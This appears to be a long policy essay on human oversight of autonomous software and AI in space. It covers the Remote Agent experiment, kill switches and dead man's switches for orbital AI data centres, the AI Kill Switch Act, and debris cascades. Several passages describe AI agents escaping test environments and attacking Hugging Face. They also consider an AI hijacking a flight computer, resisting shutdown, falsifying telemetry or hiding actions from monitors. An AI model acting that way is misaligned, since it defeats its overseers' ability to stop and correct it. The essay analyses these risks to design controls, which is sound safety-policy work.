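Space agencies have worked under this limit for decades, mostly by having people decide in advance. In the usual method, described in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), a large team of experts writes a detailed list of commands, each with a set time, and checks it against the spacecraft's known limits. The team has therefore approved every step, even though nobody can react while the spacecraft carries out the commands.

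A sequence cannot allow for everything, so engineers also give spacecraft a safe mode, which typically includes turning the solar panels towards the Sun. Safe mode gives people on Earth more time to respond despite the light delay. If the spacecraft has power and keeps a steady temperature, a fault that might have destroyed it within an hour can wait for days. Perseverance also gives its drivers more time when it finds no safe path and stops.

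Safe mode can disrupt a mission for days. On 6 May 1999, an anomaly made NASA's probe Deep Space 1 enter a safe state, and the team needed about a week to recover fully. Controllers also plan for safe mode about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. They suspend the robots' activities during this period, but a crew has to keep working. McBrayer and colleagues calculated that the eight disruptions between 2034 and 2049 will last from 9 to 16 days, assuming that communication fails when Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun.

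NASA could avoid this blackout by placing a relay satellite at one of two points in Earth's orbit around the Sun, far ahead of the planet or far behind it, so that signals pass well clear of the Sun. The detour would add about five minutes to the one-way delay, but operators who can afford the satellite could shorten the wait by weeks.

A lander halfway to the surface cannot stop and wait for instructions, and waiting does not make a satellite in another's path any safer, so people have to set an action envelope in advance and let the software choose within it. For example, they might let a satellite change its orbit by a few kilometres but forbid it to approach another satellite. This works only if people can predict which actions would be dangerous and the software cannot get around the limits. OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments that were also meant to limit what software could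 do. Nobody needs to worry that Perseverance will attack its own safeguards, but a general-purpose agent on a spacecraft would need limits that it could not rewrite.

### The Remote Agent experiment

NASA tested giving software a much wider range of actions in May 1999, when it let an AI program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 probe. According to NASA, the probe was then more than 96 million km from Earth. A signal took over five minutes to arrive, so controllers had to wait nearly eleven minutes to see the result of a command. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues call this the first operational use of AI during space flight in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

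Controllers gave Remote Agent goals instead of a command sequence. A goal might be to photograph asteroids for navigation or to run the probe's ion engine for a certain time. Remote Agent's planner worked out a schedule, which a component called the executive carried out. Diagnostic software compared the probe's behaviour with a model of how it should behave, and suggested repairs when the two differed.

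The mission's managers reduced the scope of the test before it began. They did not want Remote Agent to switch off the camera, because they worried about the effect on the camera's temperature. They also cut the engine's planned running time from about four days to about 12 hours, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid flyby planned for July. A separate program in the ordinary flight software handled all communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. Ground controllers or the probe's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command.

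The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday, 17 May. Remote Agent made its first plan, then made another when engineers simulated a camera switch stuck on. Around seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the engine as expected. Its executive had stopped making progress, although the probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team sent simple commands to gather information and then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found a deadlock, in which two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

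The engineers wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. They thought that the team had not tested it enough and that the fault was unlikely to recur. Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour version of the experiment to cover the remaining 30% of its objectives. Remote Agent ran it on Friday with the uncorrected code. Another program failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped trying to start the engine. It then completed the other tasks, and the team counted all the experiment's objectives as met.

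Light delay hardly affected this response. The team spent most of a day finding the cause, whereas sending a command and seeing its result took eleven minutes. They had that long because an ion engine pushes very gently, so a few extra hours of thrust did no serious damage. If the executive had frozen in the middle of a landing, the single command that disabled it would have arrived too late.

The deadlock also exposes a weakness in action envelopes. Remote Agent failed to turn off the engine, but it did nothing its managers had forbidden. A list of permitted actions doesn't protect against that kind of failure. A simple timer outside the AI could have shut down the engine at a fixed time. Rules for autonomous spacecraft therefore need to specify what must happen if the AI does nothing, as well as what it may do.

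The two processes had competed in the same way thousands of times on the ground without locking up, and Havelund and colleagues report that the error never appeared in over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Yet in 1997 the same researchers had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive by using a model checker, a tool that works through the possible orders of events in a simplified version of a program. Building the simplified version took about 12 person-weeks. As an experiment, Remote Agent did not have to pass the tests that NASA requires of ordinary flight software, so the case is weak evidence of how well those tests work. But it suggests that a regulator should not take hundreds of trouble-free hours as proof that rare timing errors are absent.

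### Should the oversight rule depend on distance?

UNOOSA relaxes its rule from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control in deep space because people cannot intervene there in real time. It also recommends that any AI that can change a spacecraft's state or interact with other objects have a dependable fail-safe, such as automatic reversion to safe mode or a verified handover to a human operator.

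The fail-safe requirement is sound, if designers allow for moments such as a landing when safe mode is useless. The link between latency and approval is more doubtful. Since long before Remote Agent, controllers have approved individual commands for spacecraft in deep space, because they can do so before sending them. A rover can wait for permission from Earth to drill into a rock that will still be there next week. Starlink's satellites have almost no signal delay, but they avoid collisions without waiting for human approval. Whether approval is practical depends on how fast the event develops and how many decisions people have to make.

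Near Earth, a supervisor "on the loop" can override a system while it acts, but a supervisor of a system at Mars reads about the action afterwards and can change only what happens next. The Space Review article's term for this, "deferred accountability", is more accurate. Its author suggests that military spacecraft keep tamper-proof records of every decision they make while out of contact, so that commanders can examine them later. Such records would help after a bad decision but would not prevent it.

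The code of practice that UNOOSA recommends to governments calls only for oversight appropriate to the context. The March brief, by contrast, would require human approval for all operations in low Earth orbit where latency is under half a second. The threshold is odd because a signal can travel to geostationary orbit and back in half that time, yet the brief does not mention geostationary satellites, which are far above low Earth orbit. The larger problem is that automated collision avoidance already operates without the human approval that the rule would require.

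SpaceX could obey a rule that a person must approve every avoidance manoeuvre if it paid for enough engineers. If each of Starlink's 300,000 or so manoeuvres a year took an hour to assess, SpaceX would need about 170 engineers working 1,800 hours a year. A million satellites that manoeuvred equally often would need roughly 20,000 engineers. Easterbrook thought this kind of difference in cost gave no reason to change the law. But the rule could easily make orbit more dangerous, because people who approve thousands of similar manoeuvres will probably start to approve them without thinking, and a satellite that waits for a tired engineer may be hit.

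SpaceX's engineers set the collision probability at which a Starlink satellite must move. One could count this as approving the manoeuvres, but it is approval in advance, which is how an action envelope works, and the brief reserves action envelopes for missions farther out. If the rule allows advance approval for Starlink, it no longer treats low Earth orbit differently from Mars.

People are more useful for decisions that are rare and hard to predict. Azcárate Ortega argues that generative AI cannot improvise as a person can, and that a tense encounter between satellites may still need a human at least on the loop. She is especially concerned about actions that could escalate a dispute or raise questions of liability. Another proposal in the March brief, which suits these cases better, would use hard-wired limits to keep autonomous spacecraft away from sites such as the International Space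 Station or a lunar outpost unless they have authorisation that bypasses the AI. This rule depends on what the spacecraft is about to do, so it makes as much sense at the Moon as in low Earth orbit.

On a crewed mission, the person in the loop does not have to be on Earth. Someone in a Mars habitat could override the life-support software within seconds, so UNOOSA's reason for relaxing the rule in deep space would not apply there, even though the habitat is as far from Earth as any Mars rover.

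To stop a machine quickly, however, the crew would have to be near it or in contact with it. In the mission that McBrayer and colleagues studied, two astronauts land on Mars and two stay in orbit. Unless other satellites relay the signal, the orbiting ship can communicate with a landing site in the northern hemisphere for just under eight hours at a time, followed by a gap of nearly 17 hours. During those gaps, only the two people on the surface could quickly stop a machine there.

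A crew on Mars would need enough information to decide without help from Earth. Mavrakis and colleagues cite research on the International Space Station in which delays of just 50 seconds in communication with mission control worsened astronauts' performance, stress and mood. Some of the astronauts suggested giving crews more autonomy. A rule that requires human approval on Mars should therefore let the crew give that approval, and mission planners would have to train them to judge when to refuse.

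## Can an AI system in space be stopped if nobody can reach it?

A command that arrives in time still fails if nothing on board obeys it. If commands fail in a data centre on the ground, staff can unplug the machines. Leicht argues that much of today's control over AI rests on this kind of physical access. If an AI system or its owner ignored every order, the US government could send the National Guard to cut the cables or have the electricity company turn off the substation, but it could do neither in orbit.

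Leicht accepts that American companies launching from American sites would remain under American law, so a court could order them to shut down their orbital computers. But he worries that a company that believes it is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might stop cooperating with the government, or that the AI system on the satellites might stop responding to anyone on Earth. The government could then try to shoot down its own industry's satellites or "hope the legal entity still cares about injunctions".

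Leicht thinks that if officials could only leave a system running or destroy its satellites, they might fail to act against a dangerous system, or might destroy valuable satellites because of a mild fault. He proposes remote oversight and a kill switch that could shut the system down from a distance. Companies would have to install both before they put enough computing power in orbit to pose a serious danger.

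### When the company refuses, and when the AI does

One reply to Leicht is that an orbital data centre still has an owner on the ground. If a Californian company ran a model on 5,000 satellites and defied an order to shut it down, a court could fine the company, freeze its accounts and jail its executives for contempt. The company's engineers, most of its customers and its antennas would also be on Earth.

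Such a company may depend on its government more than the owner of an ordinary data centre does. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one reader pointed out that a company building on the ground can look for a lenient country, while one building in orbit needs radio spectrum and a launch licence and has practically one choice of where to get them. It might register its satellites under a flag of convenience, as shipowners do, but it would still need someone to launch them.

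Leicht expects some of this leverage to weaken. He thinks AI agents will eventually do most AI research, leaving a government with fewer employees to pressure. And a company that believes it is weeks from superintelligence may not care about a fine. If such a company locked its doors on the ground, the police could break them down, but in orbit the government would need someone inside the company to cooperate. This difference matters only if the directors are willing to go to prison and enough of the staff are willing to follow them. In most disputes between a government and a company, the courts would probably be enough.

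Leicht's argument is much stronger when the AI refuses to shut down. In that case the company wants the system off as much as the government does, so fines and arrests achieve nothing. The company needs a way to turn off the chips without relying on the AI.

Whether operators can stop an AI system in orbit depends on how engineers built the satellite. The language model on Starcloud-1 was a payload, and operators routinely use a satellite's flight computer to turn payloads on and off from the ground. A model in that position cannot keep itself running unless it first takes over the flight computer. It might manage that. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An agent in orbit could try the same methods on any flight computer that shares a network with it.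 A switch in the power supply that no software on the AI chips can operate would be much harder to defeat. If engineers have put the model in charge of the whole spacecraft, it does not need to break in, and a separate switch may be the only protection.

### The off switch that satellites already have

Governments already require satellites to have an off switch, but only for their radios. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, are a treaty that binds nearly every country. No. 22.1 requires satellites to carry devices to "ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" when the regulations require it. The FCC has a similar rule for the satellites it licenses. When the commission began to rewrite its satellite rules in 2025, Section 25.207 required satellites to be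 able to stop their emissions and listed battery life, timers and ground commands as acceptable means.

These rules are meant to prevent interference. A satellite that transmits on the wrong frequency can drown out other people's signals, and no technician can visit it to turn it off. Regulators therefore made builders install the switch before launch, which is what Leicht wants for AI. The FCC's list also includes timers and limited battery life, which stop the transmitter even if the satellite can't receive a command from the ground.

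On 5 April 2010, Intelsat's Galaxy 15, a satellite that relayed television signals from geostationary orbit, stopped responding to commands, but its transmitters stayed on. Intelsat repeatedly told it to shut down, and in May tried to force its payload off with a stronger signal, but neither worked. Galaxy 15 drifted along the geostationary belt past other companies' satellites, still able to amplify and rebroadcast any signal it picked up on its frequencies. Those companies had to work around it to protect their customers' broadcasts.

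Engineers expected Galaxy 15 to lose its orientation within a few months, so that its solar panels would no longer face the Sun and its batteries would run down. That took until late December. Once the batteries were empty, the electronics reset and the satellite began to accept commands again. Intelsat recovered it and later returned it to service.

Intelsat could turn off Galaxy 15 only through equipment that had failed. It sent commands for eight months without effect, and the problem ended only when the satellite lost power. No AI was involved, and nothing on board was resisting shutdown. An AI system that had taken over the command receiver would leave its operators equally unable to turn it off, and it might also avoid losing power by keeping its solar panels facing the Sun.

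The radio rules would not be enough to stop an AI system even if the switch worked perfectly, because a satellite's transmitter and computer are separate. If the operator turns off the transmitter, the AI chips still get electricity from the solar panels and can keep computing. If the AI steers the satellite, it can also still fire the thrusters.

The satellite might not even stop transmitting, because the ITU's rules cover radio waves, which they define as waves below 3,000 gigahertz, and laser light has a far higher frequency. Google plans to connect its Suncatcher satellites with lasers, and a laser link could keep carrying data after every radio transmitter had stopped. Turning off the radio also means the operator loses the data that would show whether the computer had stopped.

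### Cutting the links to the ground

A government could also close the ground stations. Leicht doubts this would give it lasting leverage in an extreme case. Losing a station hurts its owner and reduces traffic for a while, but the owner can move to a backup site, and the AI agents in orbit keep running.

The way data would travel supports his doubt about any single station. Forethought describes a customer's request going up to one satellite and then passing between satellites until it reaches the one with the chips, which is usually not overhead. The answer returns the same way. For a 100-gigabyte job sent through a fast optical ground station, Forethought estimates that the transfer takes about eight seconds and the detour through the network adds less than a fifth of a second. An operator that lost a station in Texas could therefore send its traffic through Norway, and most customers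 would not notice.

Closing every station, by contrast, would be a severe threat to a company that had refused an order, because it would lose its connection to its customers and therefore its income. The closure would also contain a rogue AI system, because an agent that cannot exchange data with Earth cannot break into computers here, steal credentials or copy itself to a data centre on the ground. It could still compute, and it might be able to move its satellites or jam other people's signals, but it would have lost access to most of what it could harm.

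But the shutdown command normally goes through ground stations too, so a government that seized all of them might cut off the people trying to turn the system off. It would do better to close the links that carry customers' data and keep the command antennas working. SpaceX's licence for Starmind would make that easier, because it covers radio links for emergency command.

### Waiting for the chips to fail

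The government can also refuse to let the company launch replacements. This takes longer than anything else on the list, but it needs no cooperation from the satellites, because chips fail and nobody in orbit can change them. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9% of its computing power each year to dead chips, radiation and mechanical faults. If the rate stays constant, the share that still works after *t* years is

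*share working = 0.91ᵗ*

At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 62% of the chips still work after five years (0.91⁵), and half have failed after about 7.3 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.91). The 38% that fail within five years match Forethought's estimate that operators would need about 38% extra supporting hardware to make up for the losses.

The true rate may be higher. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* explains that continuous radiation gradually damages a chip's structure until the chip stops working. The reader who commented on Forethought's report mentioned evidence that ordinary commercial chips survive five years' worth of radiation in low orbit, but added that a chip that runs hot for those five years might fare worse. The next table compares Forethought's rate with one twice as high.

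| Years without replacements | Still working at 9% a year | Still working at 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 62% | 37% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |

These losses would worry a company, because it would lose a third to two thirds of its capacity within five years while its competitors on the ground installed newer chips. A government that could block the company's launches would have a strong bargaining position if it could wait years to settle the dispute.

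Chip failures would do very little to stop an AI system that resists shutdown. At a loss of 9% a year, about 6,200 out of 10,000 chips would still work after five years and about two after 90 years. A small model, like the one on Starcloud-1, needs only one. The satellites would fail in other ways long before then, such as by running out of propellant, and the lowest ones would fall back into the atmosphere within several years. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous system cannot wait that long. Blocking replacements limits how much an AI system in orbit can grow, but doesn't turn it off.

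### Sending a robot or a missile

Another spacecraft can reach a satellite even when people can't easily do so. In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Beidou navigation satellite near geostationary orbit and towed it to a graveyard orbit, out of the way of working satellites. A similar craft might be able to disable an orbiting data centre in place by turning its solar panels away from the Sun or cutting the cables that carry their electricity. A data centre in almost constant sunlight would have little need for large batteries, so its chips would probably soon lose power.

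But the Beidou satellite did not manoeuvre away. An orbital data centre would probably have collision-avoidance software like Starlink's, which would treat a robot sent to disable it as a collision risk. The data centre might dodge the robot even if nothing on board was trying to resist, unless the operator could first turn the software off. An operator with that much control could probably turn off the chips too.

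The number of satellites is a bigger obstacle. Leicht expects a gigawatt of computing in orbit to take about 250 launches, each carrying a few dozen satellites. At 30 per launch, that makes 7,500 satellites. A robot that could disable one a week would need 144 years to disable them all, and 100 robots would need almost a year and a half. Robots could deal with a single failed satellite or a small station such as a lunar relay, but they are a poor way to stop a large constellation.

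The last resort is to destroy the satellite. People who think Leicht exaggerates the problem often point out that satellites are more exposed than data centres on the ground. Their owners can't afford to armour them, can't easily repair them, and can't shelter them in bunkers. Nobody lives on or near them, so an attack would kill no bystanders and could not turn into a hostage siege. A government might therefore be more willing to fire on a satellite than on a data centre in Virginia.

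In February 2008, the United States shot down one of its own satellites with a missile fired from a Navy cruiser. The spy satellite, USA-193, had failed soon after launch and no longer responded to commands. Officials said they wanted to destroy its tank of toxic fuel before it reached the ground. The satellite was very low and about to fall out of orbit, so most of the fragments soon burned up.

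Debris from a data centre destroyed several hundred kilometres higher would stay in orbit for much longer, and destroying thousands of satellites would be far worse than destroying one. Lasers or other directed-energy weapons might disable satellites without breaking them apart, but nobody has shown that they could disable a whole constellation. Missiles would also have to hit every satellite that held a working copy of the model. If a copy had already reached a computer on the ground, destroying the satellites would not stop the AI.

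Leicht nevertheless makes what he calls a careful defence of anti-satellite weapons. He sees them instead as a deterrent between states. If one country let AI systems in orbit improve themselves recklessly, a rival might see this as comparable to a missile launch. He thinks the first country would be more cautious if the rival could destroy its satellites. Countries without large fleets might have no other way to exert pressure, and debris would do the most harm to whoever had the most satellites.

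Leicht also admits that such weapons are "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal", and that if countries built many of them, satellites might become so hard to insure that nobody would put data centres in orbit. Deterrence depends on the rival knowing when to act. Leicht doubts that reckless self-improvement would be a single recognisable event, and if it is gradual, no particular day would justify an attack. The threat could influence a government or company that wanted to keep its satellites, but it would be of little use once neither controlled the AI any longer.

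### A switch that needs permission to stay on

All of these methods either need something on board to cooperate or are slow or destructive. Leicht's most cautious proposal avoids this difficulty with a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone regularly signals that it may continue. An AI system could not then escape control by ignoring the ground or cutting off communication. The switch would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into a chip or device that lets an authorised party remotely verify or limit its use. Leicht notes that people already want such mechanisms to enforce a possible treaty between the United States and China, and he thinks engineers should perfect them before large constellations fly.

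In one possible version, a small circuit between the solar panels and the AI chips contains a clock and a key for checking digital signatures. Once a day, the ground sends a signed permission that is valid for seven days. Each permission has a number, and the circuit rejects any number it has already seen, so nobody can record an old message and replay it. If seven days pass without a valid permission, the circuit disconnects the chips. The flight computer has a separate power supply, so it can still steer the satellite to avoid collisions.

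If each permission lasts seven days, a rogue system could run for up to a week after people decide to stop it. A one-hour permission would stop it sooner, but a fault at a few ground stations could then shut down a healthy fleet. An ordinary shutdown command would still be useful because it works within seconds when the satellite executes it, with the dead man's switch as a backup for when it doesn't.

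The right interval also depends on distance. Without a relay satellite, a permission at Mars would have to outlast the periods when the Sun disrupts radio signals. A life-support system in a Mars habitat should not have this kind of switch, because a lost signal could kill the crew. The crew can turn off the AI by hand, as long as a simpler backup system can take over.

Someone also has to hold the key that signs the permissions. Hackers who stole it could keep a rogue system running, and even hackers who could only block the signal could shut down a whole data centre. Leicht wants governments to hold the switch, but warns that this would give them a great deal of power over anyone who uses AI in orbit, and he does not want an unconstrained executive to have that power.

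Two bodies, such as a regulator and a court, could share the power to give the chips permission to run. If the chips needed permission from both, either body could stop a dangerous system alone, but it could also shut down a company for bad reasons. If permission from one were enough, both would have to refuse before the chips stopped, which would make abuse harder but also make an emergency shutdown harder. Legislators would have to choose between these risks before launch, because the circuit has to be built for one arrangement or the other.

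### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the US Congress, would write shutdown requirements for AI into federal law. It would cover an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover the experiments on Starcloud-1, but it would probably cover a leading chatbot that ran partly in orbit.

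The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of it becoming law, and companies would then have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving work that depends on the model to a backup system.

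The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring system, sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would then have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would check.

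A company could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Defying an emergency order for a year could cost $7.3 billion, slightly more than Forethought's estimate of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram. Few companies would find it worthwhile to refuse.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the attack might not have triggered the law, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and the agents had escaped from a test.

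On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before this session ends in early January. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill switch and hopes for some bipartisan AI legislation by then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill doesn't pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

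Lieu defends the bill by writing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Leicht would agree, but he doubts that legislation of this kind would help if nobody could reach the agents. He is a little unfair to the bill, which would require a shutdown capability to be in place before an emergency. The bill doesn't mention space, but it puts the duty on the company, so the duty would apply wherever the chips were.

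The text does depend on access to the hardware in other ways. The department may verify a shutdown through audits, on-site inspections, telemetry (data that the system reports about itself) or other forensic methods. Inspectors cannot visit a satellite, so the department would rely mostly on telemetry. A dishonest company could falsify this data, and perhaps an AI system that controlled the satellite could too. Instruments outside the AI's control, such as a sealed meter measuring the chips' power use, would give better evidence.

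The problem is harder when the AI has sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The bill treats this as an emergency, and the department's remedy is to order the company to shut the system down. That makes sense on the ground, where a company whose software command has failed can cut the power, but in orbit the company may have already tried every shutdown method it has. The bill does not require the switch to work without the AI's cooperation, although the department could presumably add that requirement in its rules.

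It is also unclear who would be responsible if one company rented chips in orbit to another. The duty falls on whoever operates the AI system and earns money from it. A satellite owner that only supplied the chips might not have this duty, even though no one else could cut their power.

Much of the public debate about the bill concerns who should control the switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants to leave it with the companies that own the models, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill largely does so, because the government could give the order but would have no direct access to the companies' servers. Leicht's proposal goes further and would give the government the switch itself. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring would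 help people notice a problem sooner, but on a satellite it still has to be connected to something that can turn off the chips.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop a cyberattack immediately. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and then stop trying to do better. For example, a company could probably satisfy the present text with a shutdown command sent over a satellite's ordinary link to its ordinary flight computer. That would be enough for a model that was only a payload and had not broken out. If the model had taken over the flight computer, the company would be unable to turn it off even though it had complied with the law.

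## Which failures in space cannot be undone, and are any of them existential?

When nobody can stop a failing system in time, the harm depends on how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads. The existential claim in *AI policy for space* requires damage that is both permanent and global, but damage can be one without the other. Microbes from a rover could permanently alter Mars without hurting anyone on Earth. A false alarm about a missile attack might last ten minutes and lead to billions of deaths.

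### How long the damage lasts

A wrecked spacecraft is nearly always beyond repair, but its owner can usually build another. In 1999 NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another's was written for metric ones. A newer instrument that did much the same job reached Mars in 2006, so the mistake delayed the measurements by about seven years.

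Debris stays in orbit until the thin upper atmosphere drags it down, so its lifetime depends mostly on altitude. Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, compared the fragments from several breakups:

| Breakup | Altitude | Catalogued fragments | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapon test on the satellite Solwind, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | all gone within about 15 years |
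| Collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009 | 780 km | more than 2,000 | decades or centuries for many |
| Chinese weapon test on Fengyun-1C, 2007 | 860 km | more than 3,000 | decades or centuries for many |

SpaceX has been lowering about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026, partly so that failed satellites fall out of orbit sooner, according to SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China*. But SpaceX's plans for Starmind include orbits up to 1,002 km, where fragments could remain for centuries.

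Contamination of another world could last longer still. Under international guidelines, an ordinary Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores, and stricter limits apply in regions where microbes from Earth might grow. A rover that picks its own route could enter such a region, so mission planners have good reason to put those places outside its action envelope. In 2017, NASA steered its Cassini probe into Saturn so that it could never crash into a moon that might support life. If microbes from Earth took hold on Mars, scientists might never learn whether life had begun there independently, which would be a serious and irreversible loss to science but would not endanger human lives.

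Irreversible harm is common on Earth too. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had no way to get them back, because anyone with a copy could make more. A leaked model is more permanent than the debris from Solwind, which cleared on its own. Better models soon made LLaMA obsolete, but a model that could help people build biological weapons would stay dangerous however old it became. Permanence is therefore a poor reason to call AI in space a distinct problem, though it does justify care about which orbits companies use.

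### How a debris cascade works

Objects in low Earth orbit typically meet at about 10 km per second. Lewis and Kessler explain that at that speed, a fragment can shatter a satellite up to 1,250 times as heavy, so a 0.6 kg piece can destroy a 750 kg satellite. They estimate that one breakup produces about 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. Whether a cascade follows depends on how many of these fragments hit something before they fall into the atmosphere.

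Suppose the fragments from one breakup cause *R* further breakups on average. Each of those causes *R* more, so the expected total is

*1 + R + R² + R³ + …*

The total is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and debris keeps accumulating for as long as operators keep replacing their satellites. *R* rises with the number and size of the satellites, and falls where denser air removes fragments faster. In Lewis and Kessler's model, the critical number of satellites is the number at which *R* reaches 1. It falls quickly with altitude because the air thins quickly.

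In the March 2025 catalogue, they found that the number of objects had reached or passed the critical number at nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km. But they assumed that no satellite could steer. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, writes that this assumption probably made the result too pessimistic, because many of the objects were Starlink satellites, which can steer to avoid collisions. He added collision avoidance and disposal to the model, then tested planned constellations one at a time, each in an otherwise empty orbit.

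Starmind still exceeded its critical number. Blue Origin's Project Sunrise probably does too, because its application includes orbits up to 1,800 km, where Lewis calculates a critical number of less than one. The air there is too thin to clear the fragments from any constellation that its owner keeps replenishing. Starcloud's constellation stays below its critical number if its satellites resemble Starcloud-1, a 60 kg experiment, but slightly exceeds it if they are twice as heavy and twice as large. Commercial data centres will surely be larger than Starcloud-1.

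Lewis's test shows whether debris would grow without limit, but not how fast. The European Space Agency has simulated the next 200 years, and its annual report on the space environment (ESA, 2026) expects debris to increase even if nobody launches anything again. It warns that present trends could lead to a cascade "over the next centuries". Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, also give a timescale of decades to centuries. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in that operators could carry on afterwards, but at greater risk.

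AI contributes little to the current risk. ESA attributes 96% of the risk from objects now in low Earth orbit to dead ones, mostly spent rocket stages, which no software can steer. That share would presumably fall if companies launched a million working satellites.

### How automatic avoidance changes the risk

Automatic avoidance helps. One planned constellation of 454,000 tiny satellites passed Lewis's test, but failed it at every altitude above 360 km when he removed the satellites' ability to manoeuvre. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. An expert she quotes still expects a working Starlink satellite to collide with something eventually.

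Satellites can't avoid every collision, partly because they can dodge only tracked objects. According to ESA (2025), about 40,000 objects are tracked, but there are more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than 1 cm, which can be enough to cause catastrophic damage. Operators also have to ignore very small risks. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) reports that Starlink's threshold for moving a satellite is a one-in-100,000 chance of collision, ten times stricter than NASA's. But a fleet that ignored a million close passes a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of collision, would still average one collision a year.

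Relying on avoidance also creates a new way to fail. Thiele and colleagues measure this with what they call the CRASH Clock, the expected time until a possible collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. If the clock stands at *τ* days, the chance of at least one such event within *t* days is

*P = 1 − e^(−t/τ)*

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
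| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These figures count any two satellites that pass within 10 m, including some that would not collide. A narrower definition raises the June 2025 value to 23 days. Under both definitions, the margin has shrunk because operators have launched so many satellites. A solar storm could stop avoidance from working, and so could a faulty update sent to the whole Starlink fleet at once. Starlink's roughly 11,000 satellites depend on similar software, so they could all fail together in a way that satellites run by separate operators would not.

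Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* summarises an October note in which SpaceX described two close passes. On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 km from another spacecraft. Four and a half hours beforehand, the other spacecraft manoeuvred, which cut the predicted distance to 57 m. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved so that the two passed 1 km apart. In August 2026, the updated warning for another Starlink satellite came only 30 minutes before the pass, too late to use the thruster. The satellite turned edge-on to present a smaller target and passed 134 m from the other satellite.

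SpaceX blames the other operator for not announcing its manoeuvre. SpaceX is an interested party, but its explanation is plausible, because orbits are predictable only while satellites don't manoeuvre. The company says that operators shared planned paths for only about half of the roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites its fleet encountered in 2026. Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has* reports that the company also blamed poor coordination for a close pass in December 2025, when a satellite newly launched on a Chinese rocket came within 200 m of a Starlink satellite. The launch company replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known satellites, and that the close pass happened nearly 48 hours after its rocket released the satellite.

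Two automatic avoidance systems could also steer their satellites into each other. Ormsbee (2025) reports in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* that in 2021 the automated systems of OneWeb and SpaceX's Starlink, two rival internet constellations, both detected a possible collision between two of their satellites. OneWeb said that SpaceX switched off its automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could move its satellite safely. SpaceX disputed how dangerous the encounter had been.

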